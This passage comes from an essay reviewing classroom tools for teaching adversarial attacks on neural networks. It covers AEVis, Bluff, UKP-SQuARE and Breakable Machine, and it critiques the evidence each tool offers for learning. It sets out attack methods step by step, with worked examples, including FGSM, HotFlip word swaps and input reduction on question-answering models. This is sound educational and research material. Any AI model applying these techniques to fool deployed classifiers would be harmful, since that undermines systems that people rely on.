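Wang and colleagues then observed 16 students, most of them graduate students, in video calls of about 50 minutes. Each got a five-minute introduction to these networks and a three-minute tutorial, then explored the tool while thinking aloud. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were above 6 for everything except how easy the tool was to understand. Students rated animations higher than any other feature, though one beginner said animation alone didn't make convolution easy to understand. Students with less background needed more guidance, and some could follow a calculation without seeing why the network needed it.

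The study had no quiz or comparison group, so it is better evidence of enjoyment and ease of use than of learning. It does show that students will look for failures without being asked. One student uploaded a picture of a pizza with bell peppers, got "bell pepper" with a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" with 0.2, and suspected that a red dot had caused the second label. Another uploaded a photograph of himself, which the network labelled "espresso", and traced the activation maps backwards to find out why.

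### AEVis: an expert's search for the cause

In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Liu and colleagues describe AEVis, which they built with machine-learning experts from the team that won two contests for attacking image classifiers in 2017. The experts already knew how attacks work and wanted to find exactly where a prediction had gone wrong.

In the main case study, an expert used 11 photographs of pandas that a 101-layer network misclassified as guenon monkeys after an attack. AEVis compares the activations for the ordinary and attacked pandas at each layer. The activations were almost identical in the early layers, but their similarity dropped sharply at one later layer. The expert opened that layer and found that the feature map with the largest drop was one for black patches shaped like a panda's ear. In the next layer, a feature map for panda faces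 had also stopped responding.

This might explain why the network no longer labeled the image "panda", but not why it labeled it "monkey". The expert looked at the feature maps that respond to real monkeys and found a strong response in the top right corner of one picture, where a dark strip between two bright ones resembled a guenon's face. A different network classified the same altered panda as a beagle, apparently because the panda's black ear looked like a beagle's nose.

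The analysis in the case studies is impressive, but both experts had also helped to design AEVis. A later paper with the same title, *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), reports a quantitative experiment on the method for selecting neurons and a case study with one expert. The experiment and the case studies provide little evidence about students.

### An apple, a pear and FGSM

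A much simpler app runs on Streamlit, a service for turning Python programs into web pages. According to the developer's announcement, *Adversarial attack app! Want to confuse a neural network?*, the learner draws an apple or a pear, adds FGSM noise and watches what happens in each layer. *Introducing funny interactive learning tool (CNN)* announces a similarly named app that also shows how each layer processes a sketch, but the announcement mentions no attack.

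The attack app's announcement doesn't describe the network or report a user test, but it challenges learners to draw a fruit that resists the attack. This is a good exercise because it makes them think about how far a drawing is from the boundary between the classes. In the linear model used earlier to explain FGSM, doubling an image's score doubles the ε needed to change its predicted class. A learner who draws a resistant pear has probably drawn one that the network classifies with a large margin.

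### Four depths of view

These tools and the earlier ones show a failure at four depths. Each depth answers a different question.

| What the learner sees | Question it answers | What the learner needs to know | Which models it works for | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output | Does the model fail? | What a class and a probability are | Any classifier, though some attacks need its gradients | Adversarial-Playground, adversarial.js |
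| Heat map | Where did it look? | That each map belongs to one class and is coarse | For class activation maps, networks that average their last feature maps before scoring | AdVis.js |
| Embedding | What did it confuse the input with? | What distance between images means, and how a flat plot distorts it | Most networks with a suitable late layer | AdvEx |
| Neurons and pathways | Which parts carried the error? | Layers, filters and activations | Usually one architecture, unless somebody adapts the tool | Bluff, Massif, AEVis |

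When the classifier mistakes the panda for an armadillo, its output shows the new label and the model's confidence in it. A heat map for "armadillo" might be brightest over the panda's back, which would rule out an explanation that depends only on the background. In an embedding plot, the panda's dot might move towards the armadillos or land among a third class the learner hadn't considered. Only the neuron view can suggest that features such as scales or brown birds contributed to the error.

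The views of inner layers also depend on more decisions by the designer. A predicted label comes straight from the model, but the position of a dot depends on the projection, and whether a neuron appears in Bluff depends on a cut-off, a median and the choice of images. The name "brown bird" depends on how someone interpreted a few pictures.

Bluff discards failed attacks, so a learner who uses nothing else can't tell whether PGD fools the network on nearly every panda or on one in ten. It makes sense to start with the network's output and the attack's success rate, then look at the inner layers once there is a particular failure to explain.

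### Does a highlighted pathway cause the error?

A neuron can become much more active during an attack without affecting the answer much. Suppose the invented layer from earlier feeds directly into the final decision. The network multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and answers "armadillo" if the total is positive.

| Neuron responds to | Weight towards "armadillo" | Activation before → after attack | Contribution to the change in the total |
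| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-and-white patches | −0.5 | 9 → 4 | +2.5 |
| Dark eyes on a pale face | 0 | 7 → 6 | 0 |
| Scales | +1 | 1 → 5 | +4 |
| Brown birds | +0.1 | 2 → 7 | +0.5 |
| Grass | 0 | 3 → 3 | 0 |

The attack raises the total from −3.3 to +3.7. The brown-bird neuron's activation increases the most, and it is the one Bluff would colour red, but it accounts for only 0.5 of the 7-point rise. With that neuron set back to 2, the total is still +3.2 and the answer is still "armadillo". Setting the scales neuron back to 1 lowers the total to −0.3 and changes the answer back to "panda".

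In a real network, the brown-bird neuron could also act through later layers, as Das and colleagues suggest. The lines in Bluff give this some support by showing that a signal passes from one neuron to the next, but they don't show that the scales neuron would have stayed inactive without that signal.

Liu and colleagues had raised this problem two years before Bluff. In a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, the most activated feature map was one for balls, which has little to do with recognising a sheepdog. AEVis therefore doesn't rank neurons by activation alone. It looks for the smallest set S that preserves the prediction p for the image x:

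minimise (p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|²

The first term penalises any change in the prediction when the network uses only S, and the second penalises large sets. With this method, feature maps for the dog's head and ears replaced the ball in the top five. Another feature map detected a white stripe between two dark areas, which matched the stripe between a sheepdog's eyes.

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) shows that preserving the prediction isn't enough either. If a neuron receives +3 from one neighbour and −5 from another, the sum is negative, so the neuron outputs 0. If a program removes the second neighbour while looking for a small set of neurons that preserves the prediction, the neuron outputs 3. It may now help produce the right answer, and the program may label it critical, even though it output 0 when the full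 network classified the image.

Khakzar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs, keeping 10% of a network's neurons. They deliberately designed one algorithm to go wrong, and about 69% of the neurons it selected had been inactive in the full network. For an existing method started from its usual settings, the figure was still about 8%. To avoid this problem, they rank neurons by an estimate of how much each contributed to the output. The simplest estimate multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

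AEVis probably avoids the worst of this problem because it uses an approximation. An exact search for the smallest set would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues approximate it one layer at a time. The approximation ranks feature maps by the same product of activation and gradient, which is zero for an inactive feature map. Bluff uses only the activation, so it can't distinguish the scales neuron in the example from the brown-bird neuron.

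Even that product is an estimate. A direct test would change the neuron and run the network again. Das and colleagues planned to add neuron deletion to both of their tools. To be convincing, the test would need to compare deleting the highlighted neurons with deleting equally active ones that Bluff doesn't highlight, and check accuracy on ordinary images. The accuracy check is especially important for Massif's suggestion of deleting a shared neuron to stop an attack, because the network also uses that neuron for ordinary panda images. The test should then repeat the attack on the edited network, since PGD might still succeed through other neurons.

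The names people give to neurons also need testing. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, ran such a test on InceptionV1, the network in Bluff. They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate a certain neuron more, so guessing would be right half the time.

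People who saw only the two copies were right 60% of the time, compared with 67% for those who also saw feature visualisations of the neuron. Real photographs that activate the neuron helped about as much. Seeing both kinds of picture, as Bluff's users do, gave no clear further improvement. The experiment used ordinary photographs with parts covered, not attacked ones, and it gives no reason to think that attacked images are easier to interpret.

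Bluff's diagrams are therefore better as a source of hypotheses than as explanations. For example, the hypothesis that the attack makes this network detect scales in pictures of pandas is useful because somebody could test it by suppressing the scales neuron.

### One network or many

You et al. object that Bluff is hard to extend to other architectures, shows only a few instances, and leaves out information about the dataset.

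The second criticism is only partly fair. Bluff's diagram summarises hundreds of attacked images from a class, not just a few, but it doesn't give a success rate or cover all the classes together.

The first is stronger. Somebody has to choose the layers, compute the connections and produce pictures of the neurons for every new network, work that AdvEx avoids. The restriction isn't absolute, though. Das and colleagues say that their design can be extended to any network with convolutional blocks, and AEVis has worked on two quite different architectures.

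Comparing the inner layers of two models is harder still. AdvEx can compare its two copies of ResNet-34 by their accuracy and by the dot each produces for a photograph, but their neurons don't correspond one to one. Training starts from random weights, so the 128th neuron in a layer may detect scales in one network and grass in the other, even if the architecture is identical. A tool could match neurons by what they respond to, but this would add another step of interpretation.

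That may not matter much in a lesson on how one network fails. Students can learn what a convolutional layer does from a single example. The student who traced "espresso" back through CNN Explainer wanted to know why that network had got his picture wrong, not how it compared with other models, and a chart of robust accuracy wouldn't have explained the error. A suspect neuron also gives developers a specific place to start investigating, which a low accuracy score does not.

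Inner-layer tools therefore seem most useful when learners already understand the network and can test what the diagram suggests. A small network would make both easier. A page built on Tiny VGG, which has ten classes, or on the Streamlit app's two-fruit classifier could let students switch off a neuron and immediately see whether the wrong label goes away.

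## UKP-SQuARE (2023): changing words and watching the answer change

Unlike the playgrounds described so far, which work with pictures, UKP-SQuARE, a web platform from the Technical University of Darmstadt, lets students attack models that answer questions about a text. A student gives a model a passage and a question, reads its answer, then runs an attack that swaps or deletes words and sees whether the answer changes.

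### Why words need a different attack

FGSM depends on small changes to pixel values, such as from 0.50 to 0.51. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "fine".

A language model's first layer turns each word into a list of numbers. This list is called an embedding, as in AdvEx, but it represents a single word rather than a whole photograph. A program could shift a word's embedding slightly, just as FGSM shifts a pixel. But the shifted list would almost never match a real word that someone could type, so an attack on text has to change one word into another.

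Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never indistinguishable. Somebody therefore has to check that an altered text still has the same correct label, whereas with a photograph, the tiny size of the perturbation is a good reason to assume that it does.

### What a student can set and see

Fang, Puerto and Gurevych (2023) present UKP-SQuARE as a teaching tool for university courses on language processing. It offers several kinds of question-answering model, but its attacks work only on those that copy their answer from the passage.

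A model of this kind classifies each word in the passage by giving it one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. It then picks the stretch of text with the highest product of the first word's start probability and the last word's end probability. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, asked such a model "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" It answered "Stanford University", with a start probability of 0.90 and an end probability of 0.89, for a product of 0.80.

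Sachdeva, Puerto and colleagues (2022) describe the attack screen in *UKP-SQUARE v2*. After the model answers, the student opens a window and chooses one of four attack methods. For HotFlip, the student also sets how many words the attack may swap. This limit is a perturbation budget that counts changed words, as L0 counts changed pixels. The new words appear in green, and hovering over one brings back the original. A separate button colours the words that mattered most to the answer, and students can compare the coloured words for up to three models.

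In Fang and colleagues' example, HotFlip changes the answer by replacing a single full stop. They give the replacement as "wore" in the text but as "670" in the picture's caption.

### How HotFlip chooses a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed the attack mainly for models that read text one character at a time. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news story about Soweto, for instance, moved it from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. The same method works on whole words:

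1. Run the text through the model and compute the loss for the original answer. Then compute the gradient of that loss with respect to each word's embedding.
2. For each word in the text and each possible replacement, estimate how much the swap would raise the loss.
3. Make the swap with the highest estimate.
4. Run the model on the new text. Stop if the answer has changed or the attack has used up its budget, and otherwise go back to step 1.

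The estimate in step 2 is:

change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇J

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new words, and ∇J is the gradient at the old word's position. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. FGSM maximises the same sum, but in this attack the change must be the difference between the embeddings of two real words.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the old word is at (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, −2). The first candidate is at (1.2, −0.5), so the difference is (0.2, −0.5) and the estimated change in the loss is 0.2 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 1.1. The second is at (0, 1), so the difference is (−1, 1) and the estimate is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−2) = −2.5. HotFlip chooses the first, because the second would make the model's answer more probable. If that answer had a probability of 0.88, a rise of 1.1 in the loss would lower it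 to 0.29.

The next table adds a third candidate that is much further away. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Candidate | Difference from old word | Estimated change in loss | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.2, −0.5) | (0.2, −0.5) | +1.1 | 0.92 |
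| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −2.5 | 0 |
| (3, −3) | (2, −3) | +7 | 0.71 |

The third candidate has by far the highest estimate, but the gradient describes the loss near the old word, and the real change at this distance could be quite different. A distant word is also more likely to mean something else. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked whole words, they allowed only replacements with a cosine similarity above 0.8, which here leaves just the first candidate.

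The estimate is rough, but it avoids testing every swap. A 100-word passage and a 30,000-word vocabulary allow about three million single swaps. Testing each one would take a separate run of the model, while HotFlip ranks them all after one forward and one backward pass. To find several swaps that work well together, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial attacks at each stage instead of only one. UKP-SQuARE narrows the search by scoring the words in the text by importance, then replacing only the top ones.

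### Deleting words until nonsense remains

Input reduction, the second attack on the menu, tries to keep the answer the same. Feng and colleagues define the importance of a word as the drop in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here f is the probability that the model gives to its original answer y. The program estimates this from the gradient for all the words at once, deletes the least important word, and repeats. It stops when any further deletion would change the answer. For the question about the Broncos, it produced this sequence, shown here with some steps left out:

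| Question | Start and end probabilities | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.84 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first word removed from the question was "Broncos". The passage also says where the Panthers practised, so nobody could tell which team the shortened question was about. The model still became slightly more confident, and its confidence fell sharply only when "Where" was removed. In another case, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

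Crowd workers did much worse with the reduced questions. Their average score for overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 80.58 to 31.72. They preferred a reduced question to one with the same number of words deleted at random only 53.7% of the time.

A leftover word like "did" can hardly be the model's reason for its answer. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training had never taught the model to lower its confidence when a question stopped making sense. They trained it further to spread its probabilities out on reduced questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same (77.41% before, 78.03% after), while the average reduced question grew from 2.27 words to 4.97. The Tesla question was then reduced to "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence was 0.52.

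The other two attacks shorten the passage. One keeps a single stretch of text that seems to explain the answer, and the other keeps only the most important words, wherever they appear. Sachdeva and colleagues show a model that still correctly answers a question about Super Bowl 50 after the cut removes every mention of that game. They argue that a robust model would have responded that it lacked the information.

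### When the right answer changes too

If an attack changes "good" to "bad" in a film review, the model's classification should change from positive to negative. The main difficulty with text playgrounds is that a correct change like this looks the same on the screen as a mistake, so the student has to decide what the right answer to the altered text would be.

The question about the Broncos shows how much the answer depends on the edit. In the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University.

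| Edit to the question | Right answer afterwards | What would be an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "practice" becomes "train" | Stanford University | Any other answer |
| "Broncos" becomes "Panthers" | San Jose State practice facility | Still answering "Stanford University" |
| "Broncos" disappears | None, since the team is unknown | Any confident answer |

The swap in the second row could pass a similarity limit, because football teams appear in similar sentences and their embeddings may be close. A student who counts every changed answer as a successful attack would then miscount a correct response. The same edit also tests whether the model ignores the team's name, as input reduction suggested. If it does, it should answer "Stanford University" for the Panthers as well.

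Sachdeva and colleagues write that HotFlip on their platform uses "semantically similar words", but neither "wore" nor "670" is similar in meaning to a full stop. I would still count that example as an error by the model if the passage still states the answer, since a stray word doesn't alter the facts. Similarity of meaning also isn't quite the right test. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

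For most tasks, though, the meaning must be preserved for the right answer to stay the same, and automatic attacks often change it. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether two well-known synonym attacks had preserved the meaning of a text. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, both below 4, which meant "agree". One of these attacks had changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling". When the researchers tightened that attack's limits on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Ebrahimi and colleagues also set strict limits on word swaps, and under them HotFlip could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 texts, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

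Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran a larger test in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), with 378 people and nine word-based attacks on reviews. People gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones, so the attacks account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. The share for altered reviews ranged from 55.4% for the two worst attacks to 87.5% for the best. They left out HotFlip because it didn't work with the newer models in the study.

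Participants also recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unnatural texts pose no relevant threat. Requiring natural text is fair when an attacker has to convince a reader, as in the scam-message module of NeuralFortify, a later playground. But it is too strict for a lesson about how models fail, because an odd sentence can still expose a real mistake by the model.

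AllenNLP Interpret (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) is also useful here. It adds a targeted version of HotFlip and covers other tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. One of its attacks replaces "anyone" with "inadequate" in "I would recommend it to anyone!", which changes the prediction from positive to negative. Students could discuss whether the new sentence is still a recommendation.

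*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) makes the rules of an attack explicit by splitting it into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text and a search method. Qi, who had worked on Adversarial-Playground, was also on this team. A teacher who can write a little Python could loosen only the constraint on meaning and let the class see how many of the extra "successes" are real classifier errors. In the tool's best-known example, changing "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor" moved a classifier from 99% positive to 100% negative.

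### Trying by hand first

Fang and colleagues propose a flipped classroom, in which students read about the attacks at home and use them in class. The teacher introduces the topic with live examples. Students then edit the input by hand to trick the model, compare their attempts with the computed attacks, and go on to the technical details.

The order makes sense because a student will probably try a synonym or a rephrased question first, and may be surprised when HotFlip, which uses the gradient, succeeds by replacing a full stop. I would add a step in which students write down the correct answer for the altered text before running the model on it. Otherwise they may call any change in the model's answer an error.

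For homework, students train their own question-answering model, upload it to the platform and write a report, which must include attacks that expose the model's errors, an explanation of some of its answers, and a comparison with other models. Few playgrounds let learners attack a model they have trained themselves. Schools can use the online demo or install the platform on their own machines, but the project's code page, UKP Lab's *SQuARE*, describes it as experimental software.

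Fang and colleagues used the platform in a master's course and surveyed the students afterwards. All seven who replied found that it made the class more engaging, and around two-thirds thought that the explanation and attack tools helped them learn. They estimated that the homework took two to five hours with the platform and would have taken more than eight without it. Most did not think it helped them understand the difference between two methods of searching for passages, which suggests that their positive answers were sincere.

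The paper reports that 91% of participants found the platform helpful for telling types of question answering apart, which is puzzling because six of the seven participants would be 86%. More importantly, the survey only collected opinions, while the AdvEx quizzes tested what participants had learned. In a short test, students could look at pairs of original and altered texts with the model's answers and identify which of the changed answers are errors. Taking it before and after the lesson would show whether they had learned to judge an attack as well as run one.

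## Breakable Machine (2025): fooling a camera with props in the classroom

*Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a classroom game from the University of Eastern Finland in which pupils aged 10 to 15 try to fool an image classifier. They put on glasses, change the lighting or hold objects up to a camera until the classifier reports a given label, such as "doctor" or "bear", with high confidence. This "spoofing" is a targeted black-box attack done by hand.

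### How a lesson runs

The teacher opens the game on the classroom projector and picks a label, and pupils join on their phones by scanning a QR code. Each phone shows the live camera picture and the classifier's confidence in that label. A pupil who puts on a white shirt sees the confidence change immediately.

The projector shows a leaderboard of the best scores and the pictures that earned them, so pupils can copy what worked. If the leader in the "doctor" round has a pen in his pocket, others will try pens, and somebody will add a second prop. The class ends up searching much as a simple program would, by keeping the best attempt so far and trying variations on it. The teacher can hide the scores or show them only for the top few players.

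The teacher can use the same screen to pause every phone, change the challenge for the whole class or for selected pupils, and unlock two more views: a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the label, and the set of images used to train the classifier. In the presentation *AI education in Finland*, the project's leader, Tedre (2026), puts the steps in this order: pass as a doctor, explore the important features, explore the training data, then exploit the model's weaknesses to force an error. This order is sensible because pupils have to make their own guesses before they get any help.

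Hilke and colleagues show one "doctor" attempt in which the heat map highlights a white shirt, a shoestring and a pen in a pocket. The shoestring presumably stands in for a stethoscope.

Pupils should already know what training data, labels and confidence are, because the game doesn't teach these basics. Hilke and colleagues therefore recommend it as part of a longer project in which pupils first train their own classifier.

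### What runs on the phones

The classifier is MobileNet V2, which adversarial.js also uses for photographs. Hilke and colleagues fine-tuned it separately for each classification task, taking a trained network and training it further on new images and labels. The training view presumably contains only these new images, so pupils can't use it to find the cause of behavior that comes from the network's earlier training.

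The heat map is a class activation map, as in AdVis.js, with a grid of 7 × 7 cells. If the camera's view is a square about 70 centimetres across, each cell covers 10 by 10 centimetres. A pen shares its cells with the pocket and some of the shirt, so the map can't show which of them mattered. Students can test the pen's effect by taking it out and seeing whether the classifier's output changes.

Because players photograph themselves, privacy matters more here than in a game with stock pictures. The phones send their images directly to the teacher's device over the local network, and the game deletes them when the session ends. No identifiable data leaves the classroom. However, the projector shows every player's name and profile picture to the whole class.

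### The glass and the astronaut

In another example, the classifier labels an empty drinking glass "astronaut" with high confidence. The heat map can show whether the score comes from the glass or from something behind it, but not which property of the glass is responsible.

The training images offer a clue. Every astronaut in them has a round glass visor, and Hilke and colleagues suggest that this might be the reason. It's a good guess, but a visor is both round and shiny, and the astronauts may have other things in common, such as white suits. A feature that appears in every training image is only a suspect. To find out more, a pupil could separate the outline from the material:

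| Object in front of the camera | Confidence if the round outline matters | Confidence if shiny glass matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The round glass | High | High |
| A disc of dull cardboard | High | Low |
| A square glass jar | Low | High |
| A square of dull cardboard | Low | Low |

If only the round glass scores high, the network may need both properties together. The pupil should keep the distance, lighting and background the same, and try each object several times.

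The board records only each player's best score, so repeated attempts make a lucky high score more likely. If one pose in a hundred scores above 90% by luck, a pupil who tries 200 different poses has an 87% chance of getting at least one such score. A prop that seems to work once may therefore not have caused the high score.

High confidence can also come from a short list of labels. If a version of the game had only three, the glass might get a raw score of 2 for "astronaut" and −1 each for "doctor" and "bear". Softmax would turn these scores into 91% confidence in "astronaut", although a real astronaut might score 9 for that label. "Astronaut" wins because the glass resembles the other two even less. If the list also had "drinking glass", with a score of 6, the confidence in "astronaut" would drop to about 2%. Pupils should therefore check which other labels were available before concluding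 that the network mistook a glass for an astronaut.

### When is a spoof an error?

The classifier is plainly wrong about the glass. Its label of "doctor" for a pupil in a white coat with a stethoscope is harder to judge. A person might well say the same, because a photograph can't show a profession directly and clothes are often the best evidence of it.

A class could check whether a prop has really fooled the classifier by having a classmate describe each picture before anyone looks at the score. If the classifier's label is "doctor" and the classmate also says "a doctor", the costume is simply good, but if the classmate says "Mika with a shoelace round his neck", the classifier has made an error. Testing a photograph of a real doctor in a jumper would be just as useful. A classifier that fails to recognise her relies too heavily on the coat, and that matters more outside the classroom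 than whether a child in costume can pass as a doctor.

Hilke and colleagues want pupils to learn that a confident prediction can be wrong, and that glasses, lighting or a background can sway a classifier when they shouldn't. The discussion should then turn to people whom a system misjudges. Their example is automated job interviews, in which applicants get higher scores for wearing glasses or sitting in front of a bookshelf. Pupils are also supposed to ask who chose the training images and whom the errors affect. The glass and the visor lead naturally to the question about training images, but a teacher needs to raise the question about who is affected, since no one is harmed when the classifier mistakes a glass for an astronaut.

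### Props compared with computed changes

A spoof is a large change that everyone in the room can see, and it has to work through the camera. A successful spoof suggests that the network has learned to rely on something that merely accompanied the label in its training images, and that it generalises poorly to scenes those images didn't include. It isn't evidence that the network is sensitive to changes people can't see. FGSM demonstrates that sensitivity, but learners can find out almost nothing from it about the effect of visors or white coats.

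A pupil who has only played with props could therefore conclude that an alert person would always notice an attack. The pupil might also expect that adding a few photographs of drinking glasses to the training set would solve the problem. That might stop drinking glasses from fooling the classifier, but it wouldn't protect against the kind of attack that made AlexNet label unaltered-looking photographs as ostriches.

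A pupil who has only pressed an FGSM button could make the opposite mistake and think classifiers fail only when somebody with the model's weights sets out to break them. That pupil has no reason to look at the training images or to expect errors when nobody is attacking. This second gap seems worse for a 10-year-old, because errors without an attacker are the kind most people will meet. The first gap matters more for an older student who may build a system that has to withstand attacks.

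Some attacks combine props with computation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes one from 2016 in which Sharif and colleagues 3D-printed glasses frames and chose their colours by attacking a face recognition network on a computer. The network mistook a person wearing the frames for the film star Milla Jovovich. Nobody would have found those colours by trying on ordinary props, so the frames are a good next step for a class that has finished the game and wonders what the mathematics adds.

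### Erase Your Face (2020)

Spoofing had already reached classrooms in a simpler form. Teenagers and young adults at YR Media, an American network of young journalists and artists, worked with a Stanford University laboratory to make *Erase Your Face*, a web page where visitors try to hide a face from recognition software. The visitor draws over a supplied portrait with a finger or cursor. Amazon's Rekognition service then compares the result with a collection of AI-generated faces and lists any matches.

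Visitors here try to avoid being recognised, whereas pupils using Breakable Machine try to be recognised as something they are not. Unlike a classifier with fixed labels, Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score and counts a match if the score is above a cut-off. The page sets the cut-off at 80%, while Amazon recommends 99% or more for many police uses. A drawing that scores 90% would therefore count as a match at the lower setting but not at the higher one. Raising the cut-off reduces how much a visitor has to cover up, but it also makes the software less likely to pick out the wrong person.

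YR Media supplied the portraits so that people wouldn't have to upload their own faces to think critically about face recognition. The page teaches more about surveillance than about neural networks. It explains that face recognition systems misidentify darker-skinned people more often, and that half of American adults are in databases police can search.

Painting over a portrait demonstrates error less well than the glass example does. If a visitor covers the whole face, the software is right to find no match. It is wrong only if a friend could still recognise the portrait, which the page doesn't test. YR Media also mentions a University of Chicago project to "cloak" online photographs with changes people can't perceive. That would have made a good second exercise, since visitors could have compared the amount of paint they needed with a change too small to see.

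### Design students and their smartwatches

The closest work to a study of how people probe a camera classifier is Wang and An's *Explainability via Interactivity?* (2021). They built a web page for phones that runs MobileNet on photographs the user takes. It lists the three most probable labels, each with a heat map of red squares, and a slider sets how strong a region must be to appear. The page has no target label or scoreboard.

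Wang and An gave the page to 30 industrial design students, 21 of them undergraduates. None of the 30 had taken a course in AI. The students got an introduction by video because of the pandemic, then tried the page on things around them and shared screenshots. Wang and An interviewed three students, whom they call Jill, Ada and Sam, and sorted their activities into three kinds.

At the simplest, students collected results that were impressive or funny. Jill's remote control scored 100%, and the classifier labelled a chair on the cover of Sam's book a plunger. Students also tried to explain the classifier's mistakes. It labelled Jill's hair clip "snorkel" when it lay next to some cables, and she reasoned that a cable looked like the breathing tube. It labelled Ada's running shoe a sandal, with 56.5% confidence against 31.2% for "running shoe", and she blamed the shoe's two-coloured pattern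 and the poor light. Photographing the shoe again under a lamp would have helped her tell these explanations apart.

Some of the students went further and ran experiments. Ada photographed her suitcase from several sides and found that the classifier recognised the front but called the side a forklift. Sam wanted to know what made it recognise his smartwatch:

| Screen | Position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
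| Clock face showing | On his wrist | "Digital watch", 82.3% |
| Dark | On his wrist | "Digital watch", 29.1% |
| Clock face showing | Off his wrist | "Remote control" |
| Clock face showing | Around a bottle | Supported his guess that any cylinder would do |

Sam followed the method that the astronaut example calls for, changing one thing at a time and predicting the result before he took the picture. The last step is especially clever because it separates the arm from its shape. However, he apparently took only one picture for each condition. Five would have been more convincing, because a phone never stays in quite the same place.

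Wang and An conclude that their findings confirmed the tool's usefulness, but three interviews can't show that. They didn't test what the 30 students knew before or after, or count how many experimented as Sam did. The interviews do show that people without training in AI can run a controlled test on a classifier with objects from their desk. It's unclear whether a scoreboard would encourage children to run such tests or distract them from it. A player who wants to win has a reason to use every prop at once, and then can't tell which ones worked.

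### Evidence from schoolchildren

Hilke and colleagues describe their 2025 paper as "technical, non-empirical" and leave the evaluation of learning for future work. The version they published in March 2026 drops that description but still defers the evaluation. In it, they thank teachers and children who helped develop and test the game, but don't report what those teachers and children did or learned. Non-exhaustive searches found no later classroom results.

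Tedre says that 12 teachers and more than 200 children helped design the project's tools, including Breakable Machine. Their involvement makes it more likely that pupils can use the game, but it doesn't show what they learn from it. University of Eastern Finland's *Europe's best AI literacy initiative for education comes from Finland* (2026) reports more than 200,000 uses of the project's tools in over 50 countries, but that figure doesn't show what pupils learn either.

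Better evidence comes from a different lesson by members of the same group. In *Enhancing children's understanding of algorithmic biases in and with text-to-image generative AI*, Vartiainen, Kahila and colleagues (2024) ran workshops with 209 Finnish pupils in the fourth and seventh grades. When asked why AI image generators produce biased pictures, the pupils gave more explanations that referred to the data after the workshops than before. Children of about the right age can evidently learn to trace a model's behaviour back to its training images, as the astronaut example requires. But these workshops were about image generators and didn't involve trying to fool a camera.

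Teachers have also seen children respond to model failures without a game. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Opening the box* describes pupils who train a simple recognition model, carry it around the classroom on their phones and find that it can fail when the light changes or someone wears a different shirt. A model trained mostly on blonde classmates may not work for a child with brown hair, which soon leads the class to discuss bias. These pupils know what is in the training set because they put it together, while players of Breakable Machine have to look it up, which is closer to the position of anyone using a model someone else built.

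### Healthy doubt or blanket distrust

Hilke and colleagues want the game to encourage "inquiry, skepticism, and agency", and hope it can even support resistance to unjust uses of AI. There is a strong case for some scepticism, because a number such as 97% looks authoritative. Getting that number for a drinking glass quickly undermines this impression.

The game could easily make pupils too distrustful of AI, though. They win only when the classifier fails, and the board displays the most successful spoofs while hundreds of failed attempts disappear. After an hour with one small network fine-tuned for a classroom exercise, a child could conclude that any AI system can be fooled by anything. The project's supporters don't want that either. In *Generation AI*, on a European Union website, Güell Paule writes that the project teaches young people to question AI and so "builds trust in digital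 systems".

Those aims are compatible if pupils learn *when* to trust a system, and there is some reason to think they can. University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025) reports on children who watched AI models fail at puzzles and could then help the models in an "Assist Mode". The children spotted errors in both the solutions and the explanations, and came to treat AI as a tool that needs guidance rather than simply dismissing it. But they could help the AI succeed, which Breakable Machine doesn't let pupils do.

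After the spoofing round, a teacher could add an exercise in which the class photographs 30 ordinary objects that the classifier should recognise and counts how many it gets right. Pupils who have used a training tool before could then add drinking glasses to their own training set, retrain, and see whether the trick still works.

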